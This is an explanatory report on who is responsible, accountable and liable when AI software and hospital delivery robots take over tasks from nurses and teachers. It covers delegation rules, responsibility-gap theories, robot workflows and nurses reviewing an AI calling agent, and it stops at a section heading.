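# Who answers for errors when AI assistants and robots work alongside nurses and teachers

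## What nurses and teachers answer for, and what changes when a machine takes a task

Nursing and teaching are licensed professions in most countries. Nurses assess patients, treat them and watch for changes in their condition, while teachers plan and teach lessons and judge what pupils have learned. Nursing assistants have long helped by washing, feeding and weighing patients, and classroom assistants by sitting with pupils who need more time. Hospitals and schools now also give some of this work to robots and software, much of it based on artificial intelligence (AI), such as driverless carts that carry supplies and programs that monitor vital signs or mark essays. When such a system makes a mistake, someone has to explain it to the patient or the parent, and people ask who is "responsible", which can mean at least three different things.

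Responsibility, in the narrow sense, is the duty to carry out a task properly. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify what one did and to accept the consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone for harm or to bear a penalty.

Suppose a nurse asks a nursing assistant with extra training for it to test a diabetic patient's blood sugar before lunch and report any low reading at once. The assistant gets a low reading, writes it on the chart and tells nobody, and the patient passes out. The assistant was responsible for the test and the report. The nurse is accountable for delegating the task, so she must be able to explain why this patient was stable enough, why she picked this assistant, what she told him and whether she checked afterwards. If the patient sues and wins, the hospital will usually pay, because employers are liable for their staff's negligence.

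Responsibility, accountability and liability apply differently in a school. Suppose a teacher asks a classroom assistant to add up the scores of a reading test that decides who gets extra lessons. The assistant makes a mistake, and a child who needed the lessons misses a term of them. The assistant was responsible for the sums, and the teacher is accountable to the parents and the head of the school for the placement based on them. But probably no one is liable, since American courts have mostly refused to award damages for poor teaching.

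Nurses answer to their patients, their employer, a licensing board and the courts. A patient can demand an explanation and complain. An employer can retrain, discipline or dismiss the nurse. The board, a state body in the US, can restrict or take away the nurse's licence. A court can decide that the nurse did not meet the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent nurse would have done in the same circumstances. These processes are separate, so a hospital may support a nurse whom the board later suspends.

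Teachers also have a licensing body and can end up in court, but they answer mostly to their school and to pupils and parents, who can complain to the school about a mark or a report. Licensing bodies deal mostly with misconduct, such as violence or tampering with exams, and tend to leave a badly judged grade to the employer. A teacher who trusts a faulty machine will therefore mostly have to defend that decision to a parent and a boss, while a nurse may have to defend it before people who can stop her practising.

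*Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers* (Poudyal, 2026), a study of how researchers write about generative AI in higher education, offers a useful test for any claim that somebody is accountable. The claim must identify the person or body who bears the duty, the decision it covers, the expected action, the standard, the audience with a right to a justification, and some consequence if the duty goes unmet. For example, "The outputs should be verified" includes an action but almost none of the other elements.

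### How nurses delegate, and how teachers direct assistants

The common reference for American nurses is the *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019), from the American Nurses Association (ANA) and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which brings together the state licensing boards. The guidelines apply where a state's nursing law doesn't address delegation. They define delegation as letting someone perform a specific nursing activity outside that person's usual job, after training and a competence check. The term excludes an assistant's routine work, which is an "assignment", and a shift change between two nurses, which is a "handoff".

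When a nurse delegates a task, several people share responsibility. The employer names a nurse leader, who decides which tasks staff may delegate, to whom and under what circumstances. The bedside nurse decides whether to delegate a task for a particular patient, and she keeps overall accountability for that patient. The person who takes the task, the "delegatee", must accept it aloud and is then accountable for doing it correctly. The delegatee may not pass the task to anyone else, and the nurse may not delegate anything that requires clinical reasoning or nursing judgment.

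Nurses use the "five rights" of delegation to decide whether a handover is sound. In the blood sugar case, the right task is one that the hospital's written policy lets assistants do. The right circumstance is that the patient is stable; if he starts to sweat and shake, the assistant has to tell the nurse, and she has to reconsider. The right person is an assistant who has the skill, which the nurse, the employer and the assistant himself must all make sure of. The right directions and communication cover what to measure, when to do it and what to report, and the assistant must be able to ask questions and agree to do the test. Right supervision and evaluation means that the nurse monitors the work, follows up when it is done and stays close enough to step in. A nurse who can show all five has a decent answer for her employer or her board, even if the assistant then failed.

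Teachers direct assistants under much looser rules. US special-education law lets schools use assistants who are "appropriately trained and supervised" and leaves most of the details to the states. Regulations made for England in 2012 let people without a teaching qualification deliver lessons and assess pupils, as long as a qualified teacher directs and supervises them and the head teacher is satisfied that they have the skills. Nobody asks the assistant to formally accept the work, and teachers usually have little say over which assistant they get.

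Han (2026), in *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era*, suggests a reason why a list like the five rights would be harder to write for a classroom. Teachers use what they learn from one task to do another. Marking shows them what to explain again, and feedback on one essay shapes the plan for the next lesson. A teacher who hands over the marking may get back correct marks and still not know what the class misunderstood. Han would let AI write first drafts of materials, search for course resources and produce routine message templates, but would have the teacher judge pupils' reasoning and decide when to step in. The paper is an argument without new data, and its remarks on the weaknesses of AI graders may date quickly, though the point about lost information would hold even if the grader were perfect. The problem is less specific to teaching than Han makes it sound. A nurse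 who no longer washes her patients may miss the start of a bedsore, yet nursing still drew a line between task and judgment.

### Why a machine cannot be a delegatee

Now put a machine where the nursing assistant stood: a sensor under the patient's skin, and a program that reads it and sends an alert to the nurse's phone. Much of the old scheme carries over. The hospital can write the task into its policy, restrict the program to stable patients and test its accuracy on more readings than an assistant will take in a career. What does not carry over is easiest to see as an argument:

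1. A nurse may delegate only to someone who is competent and who accepts the task.
2. Acceptance means something because the person could have refused. ANA and NCSBN tell assistants to turn down work for which they lack the training.
3. By accepting, the assistant becomes accountable for doing the task correctly.
4. An accountable person can explain a failure and can suffer for it, through a warning, say, or the loss of a job.
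5. A program holds no licence, takes on no duty, and loses nothing when the hospital switches it off.
6. Therefore the assistant's share of accountability does not pass to the program.

Programs can sometimes refuse. A chatbot can decline a request, and a monitor can show that it has lost its signal. But nobody can later ask the monitor why it took on a patient it should have turned down. Withdrawing a bad program seems to protect the next patient as well as retraining an assistant would, perhaps better, but it still leaves the patient who passed out with one fewer person to answer to him.

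ANA and NCSBN leave delegation to the nurse's discretion, and if she has doubts she should do the task herself. But a hospital that buys monitoring software turns it on for a whole ward, and the nurse, who did not choose it, may have no way to decline it. Some of these programs also produce conclusions, such as "this patient is getting worse," that would be nursing judgments if a person reached them, and she may not delegate nursing judgments to an assistant.

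For reasons like these, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, use "task allocation" for AI and reserve "delegation" for people. Task allocation means giving a task to a machine, so no one on the receiving end takes on a duty.

Perhaps an AI tool is just equipment, like a thermometer, and using it is not delegation. The nurse would then answer for using it properly and the maker for defects. This division works well for a thermometer because the nurse knows what it does and can tell when it is broken. How well it works for an AI tool depends on how much of the task the tool leaves to her.

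### Four kinds of tool

Warning systems analyse data and raise an alert. In hospitals they look for signs that a patient is getting worse; in schools they flag an essay as probably machine-written, or a pupil as likely to drop out. The nurse or teacher still makes the decision, and must still notice trouble when no alert comes.

Drafting systems produce work for a professional to approve, such as a nursing note, a lesson plan, or comments on an essay with a provisional grade. The professional's task is then only to check the draft. Her approval, often called sign-off or attestation, attaches her name to the draft, including any errors she missed.

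Conversational systems talk directly to patients or pupils, for example by phoning people before a procedure or tutoring a child in fractions. Usually no nurse or teacher is listening. They can only read a record afterwards and take over the cases that the system passes on, and by then any error has already reached the patient or pupil.

Transport robots carry medicines, linen and meals. Staff load and unload them, keep their path clear and step in when they get stuck. The robots' errors are physical, such as a collision or a drug delivered to the wrong ward. These robots matter far more in hospitals than in schools, where they have almost no part in teaching.

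Products often fall into more than one of these categories. A system that phones a patient and then writes a summary for the nurse both converses and drafts. When the nurse approves the summary, she has not approved the call, though a hospital could easily treat her as having approved both.

### Where the missing share of accountability goes

If the machine cannot take on the human assistant's share of responsibility, either no one does, the nearest professional does, or the many people who built, bought and set up the tool share it. Philosophers and social scientists named all three outcomes before the current tools existed.

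Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine describes in the operating manual how it will behave, and an operator who uses it on those terms takes over control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the description, responsibility goes back to the maker. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is.

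Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement because nobody can write the manual. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which its designers cannot read as rules, and a machine that keeps learning in use changes after they release it. His example closest to hospital nursing is a program that looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies. Its designers tuned it to almost never miss a cancer, so it sometimes finds cancer in healthy people. This was the safer choice, so blaming them for a particular false alarm would be unjust. Nobody else had enough control to be blamed either, and this is the responsibility gap. Many products in use today stay fixed between updates, which weakens his point about machines that learn in use. Keeping a language model fixed does not help much, though, because its makers still cannot list beforehand what it will write.

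In a footnote, Matthias considers the remedy that hospitals and schools now favour, in which a human expert verifies each result and takes responsibility for it. He rejects it because the cancer program was meant for places with no expert. That reason doesn't apply on a ward or in a classroom, where the expert is present. But Matthias also argues that supervision fails when the machine has information its supervisor lacks or works too fast for her to follow, which can happen even with a fully qualified nurse standing next to it. Whether she can answer for its errors therefore depends on whether she can actually control it, and that has to be checked for each tool.

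Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, object that AI does not necessarily open a responsibility gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. They separate causing a harm from deserving blame for it, and both from role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, such as a teacher's duty to keep the classroom safe. These duties remain when a machine is autonomous, and anyone who neglects them can properly be blamed. If anything, the developer's duties become heavier, because the machine's decisions are hard to predict. By that reasoning, a hospital that turned on a program without testing it on its own patients could hardly claim that nobody was responsible. That leaves cases in which everyone did their duty and the machine still erred. Matthias himself accepts one such case, in which a technician steering a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm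 loses it in a hole, nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. A harmed patient may accept such an outcome too, provided that someone still owes her an explanation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even with little control over the failure. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the reputation of the technology. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Headlines blamed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level and managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident.

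Her other main case, the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 with 228 people aboard, shows the mechanism more clearly. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot gave up control, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. A drafting tool whose maker specifies "for review by a clinician" puts the clinician in the same position, because every error that gets through counts as a failure of review. Teachers can end up in this position too. Poudyal warns that educators may have to vouch that students' work is authentic without enough time, consistent policy or control over the platforms.

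Elish raises a hospital counterexample to her own idea. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display led technicians to believe that no dose had gone out, so they gave another. The technicians did not become the crumple zone; patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish explains that the facts came out slowly, after investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could not have seen it. Operators are more likely to be blamed when they could tell that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it. Elish studied public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. An operator who becomes a crumple zone may still be partly at fault, since the operators at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse.

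In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is "difficult even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible. He calls this the problem of many hands. The same problem can arise on a hospital ward, for example when a company trained the warning system on other hospitals' patients, a committee bought it, a technician set the alert threshold, a manager cut the night shift, and a nurse missed the one alert that mattered. Thompson asks whether each person's conduct contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejects the two usual alternatives, which are to blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole.

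Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects an official's excuse that someone else would have done the same. If that excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and nobody is responsible. People who say "I had no choice" usually had choices, but unpleasant ones. On his view, a nurse who clicked through forty alerts in an hour is therefore still responsible, but one has to ask what she could realistically have done instead and who arranged her work that way.

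Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, distinguish two problems of "many hands". One is a void, an outcome for which nobody is responsible. The other is fragmentation, where several people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. They prove that when no single person can dictate the result, a procedure can rule out voids only if it allows fragmentation. On a ward, then, one cannot demand both that somebody always answers and that one person answers for everything, unless that person controls everything, which the nurse does not. The proof assumes that everyone involved knows the situation they are deciding in, but a nurse seldom knows how the alerts were tuned.

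Thompson later proposed appointing overseers who answer for the design of the organisation itself, so that someone is responsible when a known flaw goes unfixed. Nursing already has something close to this for human helpers, in the nurse leader whom ANA and NCSBN require every employer to name. Such overseers are harder to appoint for AI tools. Thompson wants them to be both independent and well informed, and he concedes that the two are in tension. In a hospital or a school district, the people who know a tool best are often its maker's staff and the managers who chose to buy it, so they are not independent.

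## Hospital robots and the staff who work around them

Delivery robots need people's help on every trip, but a hospital can buy one without deciding who will provide it. Responsibility for errors should otherwise be easy to assign, because pushing a linen cart down a corridor takes no nursing judgment and it is clear whether the cart reached the right ward.

### What the robots do

The TUG, made by the American company Aethon, is a self-driving robot that carries medicines, meals, linen and waste. Aethon's parent company, the Singaporean group ST Engineering (2025), announced a partnership to connect the robots to Oracle's inventory software. University Health runs 23 of them, according to Aethon. Parkview Regional Medical Center in Indiana has 11, and its robots made 41,510 deliveries in 2023, according to Parkview's *Newest fleet of robots continue supporting safety and efficiency at PRMC*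 (2024).

Moxi, a robot from Diligent Robotics, fetches supplies and delivers medicines and lab samples in more than 25 American hospitals, according to Diligent Robotics (2026). It can press lift buttons. In 2025 nurses still could not give it spoken instructions, according to *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025). Serve Robotics, which makes pavement delivery robots, bought Diligent in January 2026 for $29 million, The Robot Report noted, and in August Diligent began to roll out Moxi 2.0.

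Diligent trains Moxi's software on data from the whole fleet and sends out the improvements as updates. A nurse who has learned where the robot tends to get stuck may find that it behaves differently after an update. This is a mild version of Matthias's worry about machines that change after their designers release them.

These robots fetch and carry, but a nurse still takes the medicine out of the drawer and gives it to the patient. Robots that come closer to bedside care are mostly still in trials. *Striving for Presence on a Hospital Ward* (2026) describes one of them, Välkky, a humanoid robot that nurses operated remotely on a Finnish ward in 2023. Accountability is simpler with Välkky than with a self-driving machine because a nurse directs it.

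### One delivery, from request to handover

Suppose a hospital pharmacy sends a bag of antibiotic to a ward by robot. Hospitals arrange this differently, but the work and the possible failures are roughly as follows.

| Step | What can go wrong | Who notices | Who fixes it | Where a record may exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Nobody sends for the robot | The ward nurse, when the dose is due | Pharmacy | Pharmacy system |
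| Loading | Wrong drawer or wrong destination | Often nobody until the robot arrives | Pharmacy, once the ward phones | Robot's log, as a normal trip |
| Travel | Blocked path, outdated map, breakdown | Whoever is in the corridor | A passer-by, a technician or the maker | Robot's log |
| Lift | Long wait, robot stuck at the door | People waiting for the lift | A passer-by or a technician | Robot's log |
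| Handover | Nobody is free to unload, or the wrong person does | The ward nurse | The ward nurse | Robot's log until the drawer opens, ward notes afterwards |
| Exception | The robot is out of service | Pharmacy or the ward | Someone who carries the load by hand | Maintenance file, if anyone reports it |

*Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a systematic review, describes the TUG system, in which a pharmacy worker summons the robot, enters the order of its stops and loads it. The robot did not carry drugs for immediate use or controlled drugs such as opioids. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a similar system at a Chinese hospital, where staff put each ward's infusions in a separate box and enter the department on a screen. The hospital introduced robots partly because people carrying the bags sometimes took the wrong ones. The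 robots prevent that mistake during delivery, but if a worker enters the wrong department, the robot will take the bags to the wrong ward.

The robot's maker helps determine where it travels. Aethon maps the building and programs the robots to suit the hospital's workflow (Aethon, 2024), so someone has to tell Aethon if the hospital renumbers its rooms. A nurse who finds the robot at the wrong door cannot correct the map. She can open the drawer with a fingerprint or similar check and take the bag out, or she can leave the bag inside.

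The records are also split between systems. Healthcare Innovation's older article *A Futuristic Edge* explains that one hospital sent data from its TUG robots to its equipment-tracking system and saw no need to connect it to patient records. Under that arrangement, a late trip is recorded in one database and a late dose in another, so a nurse who wants to prove that the robot caused the delay has to ask the logistics department for its data. Healthcare Innovation's *Robots Expand Delivery Options with Seamless Integration* recommends newer models because their tracking helps to show who had an item and when.

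### The work that robots create

*Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) reports ethnographic fieldwork in a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. The robot came from Aethon, which used the findings to improve the design, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*. Staff on an acute medical ward barely tolerated the robot because it interrupted their work (*Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*), whereas staff in the maternity unit liked it.

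*A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010), a short study summary, describes a hospital robot that carried linen at fixed times. If nobody was there to load it, the trip failed. On the medical ward, which treated cancer patients, emergencies kept pulling staff away. In the maternity unit, a maintenance worker who did not have to move patients was always around to load the robot. The robot was useful where somebody had time to load it, so a successful trial on a quiet ward is little evidence that it would work on a busy one.

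The TUG study in *Use of Robots in Critical Care* shows how a robot can shift work from one department to another. The time between the pharmacy receiving an order and sending it out fell by 29.6 percent, and the hospital saved an estimated $14,100 a year in technicians' time. Nurses rated the robot well for reliability, although problems with its power supply and cart sometimes stopped it working. But they were unhappy that they now had to spend time sorting and storing the medicines, which technicians used to do on delivery.

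*New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies of hospital robots, including surgical and social ones. Five reported that robots added to workload and errors, six that they made roles and responsibilities unclear, and three that staff had to take on new tasks against their will. Seven, however, found that robots reduced workload and left more time for care. The reviewers had high confidence in both workload findings, which are compatible if the effect depends on the ward, as it did in Mutlu and Forlizzi's study.

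Looking after a robot is a form of supervision, added to a shift that was already full. Staff on geriatric wards and in long-term care homes in Canada tried a robot for communicating with residents' families and others. According to *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes*, it could have saved them work, but the same understaffed teams had to maintain and troubleshoot it, and they then struggled to use it at all.

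Siwek and Świetlicka (2026), in *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, tried to count the tasks that delivery robots create for staff. They replayed 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg in a computer simulation in which two robots shared the deliveries with human porters. Staff had to load each robot, receive its load and clean it after it carried specimens or instruments, about 2.5 tasks per trip. A program chose which requests went to the robots to keep delays low. When porters had to do some or all of this work, 46 percent of the robots' trips started while no porter was free, compared with 18 percent when the simulation picked trips at random. The program tended to send a robot when many jobs were waiting, which is also when staff are busy.

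Under a stricter rule, a robot set off only if idle workers could serve it. This cut the calls by almost half and reduced delays, mostly because the hospital used the robots less. Human porters working alone were still the quickest on average. The robots did save staff time in the model when workers stationed on the wards did the loading and unloading. Porters got back 55 minutes a day for their other duties, and the ward workers lost only about two minutes between them. But the model placed one such worker at each of 95 locations, which few hospitals could afford. It also used assumptions about how long handling takes and what each request contained, because the Freiburg records lacked these details.

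Hospitals report much larger time savings than the Freiburg simulation, which found that robots saved four to five minutes a trip after subtracting the time people spent helping them. In a statement published by Diligent, Children's Hospital Los Angeles credits its Moxi robots with 40,000 deliveries and over 16,000 hours of staff time saved, or about 24 minutes a delivery. Parkview estimates that its TUGs do the work of 20 full-time employees, which is about an hour a delivery if a full-time year is 2,080 hours. Buildings and loads differ, but the gap is wide enough that the hospitals probably counted the walking that staff avoided and left out the work that the robots added.

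Even when delivery robots save nurses time, it may come in short fragments. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) points out that an automated trip does not prove that a nurse gained an unbroken stretch of time to spend on patients. Siwek and Świetlicka summarise a seven-month study on a nuclear medicine ward, where a delivery robot and a communication app had no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* notes that few assistive robots for hospitals have gone through lengthy field tests. One example it gives of such a test is a 125-day trial of drug deliveries to two units.

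### What nurses say about errors by robots

The robotics evaluations that El Arab and colleagues reviewed involved no nurses or patients, so most of what is known about nurses' views of robot errors comes from surveys and interviews. In *Are nurses and patients willing to work with service robots in healthcare?*, El-Gazar, Abdelhafez and colleagues (2024) surveyed 306 nurses in public hospitals in Port Said, Egypt, and interviewed 16. The nurses' intention to accept robots averaged 2.65 on a scale of 1 to 5. Eleven of the 16 interviewed were unsure how work and accountability would be divided. One asked, "Who will be accountable if something goes wrong?", and several wondered whether it would be the nurse overseeing the robot. The 467 patients surveyed were more reluctant, averaging 2.16, though none had ever dealt with a robot.

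Critical care nurses in Istanbul had less doubt about who would answer for errors. For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held seven focus groups with 38 of them between April and June 2026 to discuss five invented scenarios, including one in which an AI gave persuasive but misleading advice. "We cannot blame AI," said one nurse. He thought that if he followed a recommendation without questioning it and the patient came to harm, the fault would be his. Because the nurses expected to be blamed, they also wanted the authority. They would not let a robot give medication by itself or enter a patient's room without a nurse present, though one said a better robot might someday give drugs under his supervision. Some objected to any physical contact between robots and patients, and one would not trust a robot with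 children, for whom a small mistake can be fatal. They were happy for robots to take over transport and heavy work, as long as a nurse could stop them.

Both studies recorded nurses' expectations. In Istanbul, 92 percent of the nurses had never or rarely used AI for problems in intensive care, and their average age was 28. People who work with a robot every day might trust it more, or they might have more complaints. If the Istanbul nurses are right that they will be blamed for errors, they have good reason to refuse to let robots do tasks they cannot watch. The Egyptian nurses' uncertainty reflects badly on hospitals, which could decide who is responsible before a robot arrives.

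### A proposal to keep the nurse in charge

Kim (2026), in *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics*, proposes setting limits in advance by restricting robots to tasks whose errors are manageable and reversible. The framework sorts nursing work into four zones. Robots may work alone on low-risk logistics that involve no patient contact, such as moving supplies from a storeroom to the nurses' station. They need a nurse's confirmation before bringing something to a particular patient's room. They may not give physical help, such as repositioning a patient, until they have passed a series of tests. They may never give medication, make clinical decisions or perform surgery.

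Nurses would teach the robot in virtual reality by demonstrating tasks, correcting its movements and marking actions as unsafe. It would then have to pass four stages:

1. a test in virtual reality;
2. a test in a computer model of the actual ward;
3. a trial of the physical robot in a clinical area without patients;
4. supervised work on a real unit.

Someone must sign off on each stage, and a robot whose performance drops goes back to an earlier one. On the ward, the robot should stop and call for help when it is uncertain. A nurse should be able to override it within half a second, and the system would log every override for review.

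These limits match what the Istanbul nurses asked for, and the sign-offs would record who let the robot onto the ward. However, nobody has built or tested the system. Kim developed it from the literature and says that designing it with nurses must come next. The framework sets no numerical thresholds, because they would depend on the task and the ward. It also leaves open how the nurse, the hospital and the maker would share legal liability, which Kim regards as unsettled.

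Comparing the proposal with the field studies raises two further problems. First, each confirmation is another interruption, and a nurse who gets twenty a shift may start to approve them without looking. Second, whether an error is reversible depends on the patient as much as on the task. If a robot takes gauze to the wrong room, staff can fix the error with a short walk, but the same error with an antibiotic may mean that a patient with sepsis gets the drug hours late.

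### Injuries, collisions and lost deliveries

Well-documented injuries from hospital delivery robots are hard to find. They may be rare, since the robots are slow and stop for obstacles. But the field studies mostly measured time, workload and attitudes, and could easily have missed a rare injury. Even if a hospital as busy as Parkview went a whole year without a serious injury, it could only be fairly confident that the true rate was below about one in 14,000 trips, which for that hospital would be about three injuries a year.

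Reports of robot errors also end up in different places. A hospital records a workplace injury if a robot knocks over a nurse, a medication error if it loses a drug, and a repair job if it stalls in a doorway. Someone who reads only one of these files will not see a pattern, and a ward may write down "dose given late" without mentioning the robot.

In a case outside hospitals, a parking attendant at Arizona State University sued the delivery company Starship Technologies in July 2026, alleging that one of its food robots backed into her and knocked her down, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). Her claims include strict product liability, which targets the maker.

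An industrial accident in 2019 is closer to the hospital problem. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* reports that a worker was labelling pallets beside an automated vehicle when it set down a load of tiles where she stood, trapping her between two pallets. Someone had changed the software to let the vehicle enter an area it had previously been kept out of. A colleague pressed the emergency stop, but it failed. The people on the spot did what they could, but the decision that mattered was made earlier by whoever changed the software.

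### The right drawer in the wrong room

A pharmacy technician puts an antibiotic for the patient in room 12 into a robot's second drawer. The robot stops at room 21 instead. The nurse there, who is expecting a delivery, opens the drawer with her fingerprint and sees another patient's name on the bag. She puts it on the counter and means to phone the pharmacy, but runs to answer an alarm. By the time she returns, the bag is gone. The patient in room 12 gets his dose four hours late and becomes sicker.

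Who answers for a robot going to the wrong room depends on why it went there. If the technician entered the wrong room number, the technician is responsible for the entry. If the hospital renumbered its rooms and nobody told the maker, the manager in charge of the change has to explain why. If the maker knew and hadn't updated the map, or if the robot lost its position, the maker has to answer for the error. The hospital also has to answer for it if staff had reported earlier mistakes and it kept the robot running.

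The nurse in room 21 did not cause the misdelivery, but she took the bag out and left it unattended, and she can fairly be asked why. She may have a good answer, since she had an alarm to deal with. Thompson would ask what she could realistically have done, and the best option was probably to shut the drawer with the bag inside. If nobody had told her to do that, her manager should explain why. The nurse in room 12 is still accountable for her patient's treatment, including noticing that a dose is overdue. How soon she should have noticed depends partly on whether she could see where the robot was.

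An investigation that starts from the robot's log will probably start with the wrong person. The last entry is the fingerprint of the nurse in room 21, but the typing error or outdated map is further back, perhaps in another department's system. The nurse could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If the bag had contained an opioid, her manager would also have had to consider theft. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), based on 53 hours of observing nurses in one American hospital, lists drug theft and staff's fear of liability among 78 barriers to using robots. Keeping controlled drugs off the robot, as the TUG hospital did, spares nurses that suspicion.

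The hospital and the maker could have prevented most of this. The drawer could stay locked until a scan matches the bag to the room. The hospital could set a written rule that nurses leave a wrong item inside, and the pharmacy could name one person who gets an alert when a drug has not reached its patient within half an hour. The nurses could only ask for these changes. Kim's confirmation step would have helped only if it required the nurse to compare the label with the room. The nurse in room 21 was expecting a delivery and would have said yes if asked only whether the robot could come in.

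## How nurses check and sign off what AI produces

When software phones a patient, answers a question, raises an alert or writes a note, its mistakes can be harder for nurses to notice than an antibiotic in the wrong room, because they may be in words no nurse heard or data nurses cannot see. Hospitals therefore have nurses check the software's work, usually under one of four arrangements that give them very different amounts of control.

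| Arrangement | What the nurse sees | Time she has | What she can change | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every output | A summary and transcript of a finished phone call | Until the patient arrives, often the next day | She can ring the patient and correct the record | Her signature and its time |
| Review on uncertainty | Only the answers that the system flags | Moments, while the patient waits | The flagged answer | The conversation, mostly with no nurse involved |
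| Alert to protocol | A flag, often without reasons | Minutes | Nothing in the alert, though she can object to the treatment | The alert and the treatment, and her reasons if she writes them down |
| Co-signature of a drafted note | A finished-looking account of a conversation she took part in | Whatever the visit or shift leaves her | Usually the text | Her name under the whole note |

Few studies follow nurses as they check and sign off AI output with real patients. El Arab and colleagues searched five databases up to September 2026 for research on "agentic" AI in nursing and closely related work, and kept 28 reports. They counted a system as agentic if it took more than one step towards a goal, used what it found along the way to change what it did next, and either used an outside tool, acted on its surroundings or handed over a case when the situation called for it. Thirteen reports described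 systems that met all three criteria, 11 described systems that failed at least one, and four gave too little detail to tell.

Only two of the 13 studies in the review covered live nursing work. One looked at a phone agent at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where nurses sign off every call. The other looked at a reception chatbot at a hospital in Shenzhen, China, where nurses stepped in only when the system reported uncertainty. The review left out preprints and conference papers, so it may have missed others.

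### Sign-off on every call

At Mount Sinai, an AI voice agent called Sofiya phones patients the day before a cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. It tells them when to come and what not to eat, and asks about allergies and medicines. It follows approved instructions, redials when nobody picks up and passes worrying answers to a nurse. The hospital does not let it advise on medicines. Annapoorna Kini, who directs the catheterisation lab, explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *Meet Sofiya, Mount Sinai's latest AI assistant* that it produces a summary after each call. A registered nurse must review every call and attest to it, and phones the patient back if something needs clearing up.

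Because the procedure is a day away, the nurse has time to correct a mistake in the AI agent's call. If the agent gave the wrong arrival time, she can call the patient with the right one before any harm is done. Her sign-off would be much less useful for advice that a patient acts on immediately.

The nurses did much more than sign. In *Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling*, Kini, Vengrenyuk and colleagues (2026) counted 806 calls in the first 90 days. After review, 295 needed nothing further, 303 needed a short clarifying call under a set protocol, and 98 turned into calls with a person. The other 110 broke off early, 48 of them because of errors in the AI system. So about half of the calls led to a phone conversation with staff, not counting those that broke off. This suggests the review was real, though it measures follow-up work, not errors caught.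 Kini told Becker's Hospital Review that she and two others reviewed all of these early calls. The hospital could therefore have worked out how many problems a single reviewer misses, but Kini and colleagues give no such figure.

El Arab and colleagues describe a larger evaluation by the same team, which covered 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients. In a batch of 800 calls, 24 (one in 33) had a reliability problem, and it is hard to keep looking carefully for something that rare. Even a careful reader would miss some faults. Kini said most of the remaining difficulties were with accents, pronunciation and the speed of speech. If the speech recognition turns one drug's name into another, the wrong drug may appear in both the transcript and the summary. The nurse could then find the mistake only from the recording, the patient or a medication list she already has.

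The evaluation also estimated nursing time at 8.9 minutes per preparation, compared with 20 minutes when nurses make the calls themselves. This comparison is weak because the two times were measured differently. Nurses reported the 20 minutes themselves, and nobody timed a group of ordinary calls over the same period. The evaluators estimated the 8.9 minutes, which includes callbacks, from the gaps between the times the portal logged when nurses signed reports.

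The method leaves out gaps of 40 minutes or more, presumably because many of those were breaks or other duties. But a long gap can also mean a hard case. If a nurse spends six minutes on each of five calls and 45 minutes on a sixth, because the patient takes a blood thinner and she has to track down the cardiologist, her true average is 12.5 minutes, but the method gives six. The method can also overestimate, since a 15-minute gap may include ten minutes spent on something else.

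Kini's claim that the agent saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months may rest on the same comparison. At the early rate of about 270 calls a month, saving 11 minutes a call comes to roughly 250 hours over five months. But Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) reports that Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, testified to the New York City Council in November 2025 that nurses must still check the agent's work. If the calls themselves take none of the nurses' time, checking is the main work left, and a manager who wants to save more hours will try to cut the time spent on it.

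UC San Diego Health has a voice tool for patients preparing for gastrointestinal procedures that identifies which patients need a nurse's follow-up, according to the health system's *First of its kind AI voice tool redefines GI procedure prep*. This spares nurses the routine calls, but the tool also determines which of its calls a nurse looks into.

### Review only when the system reports uncertainty

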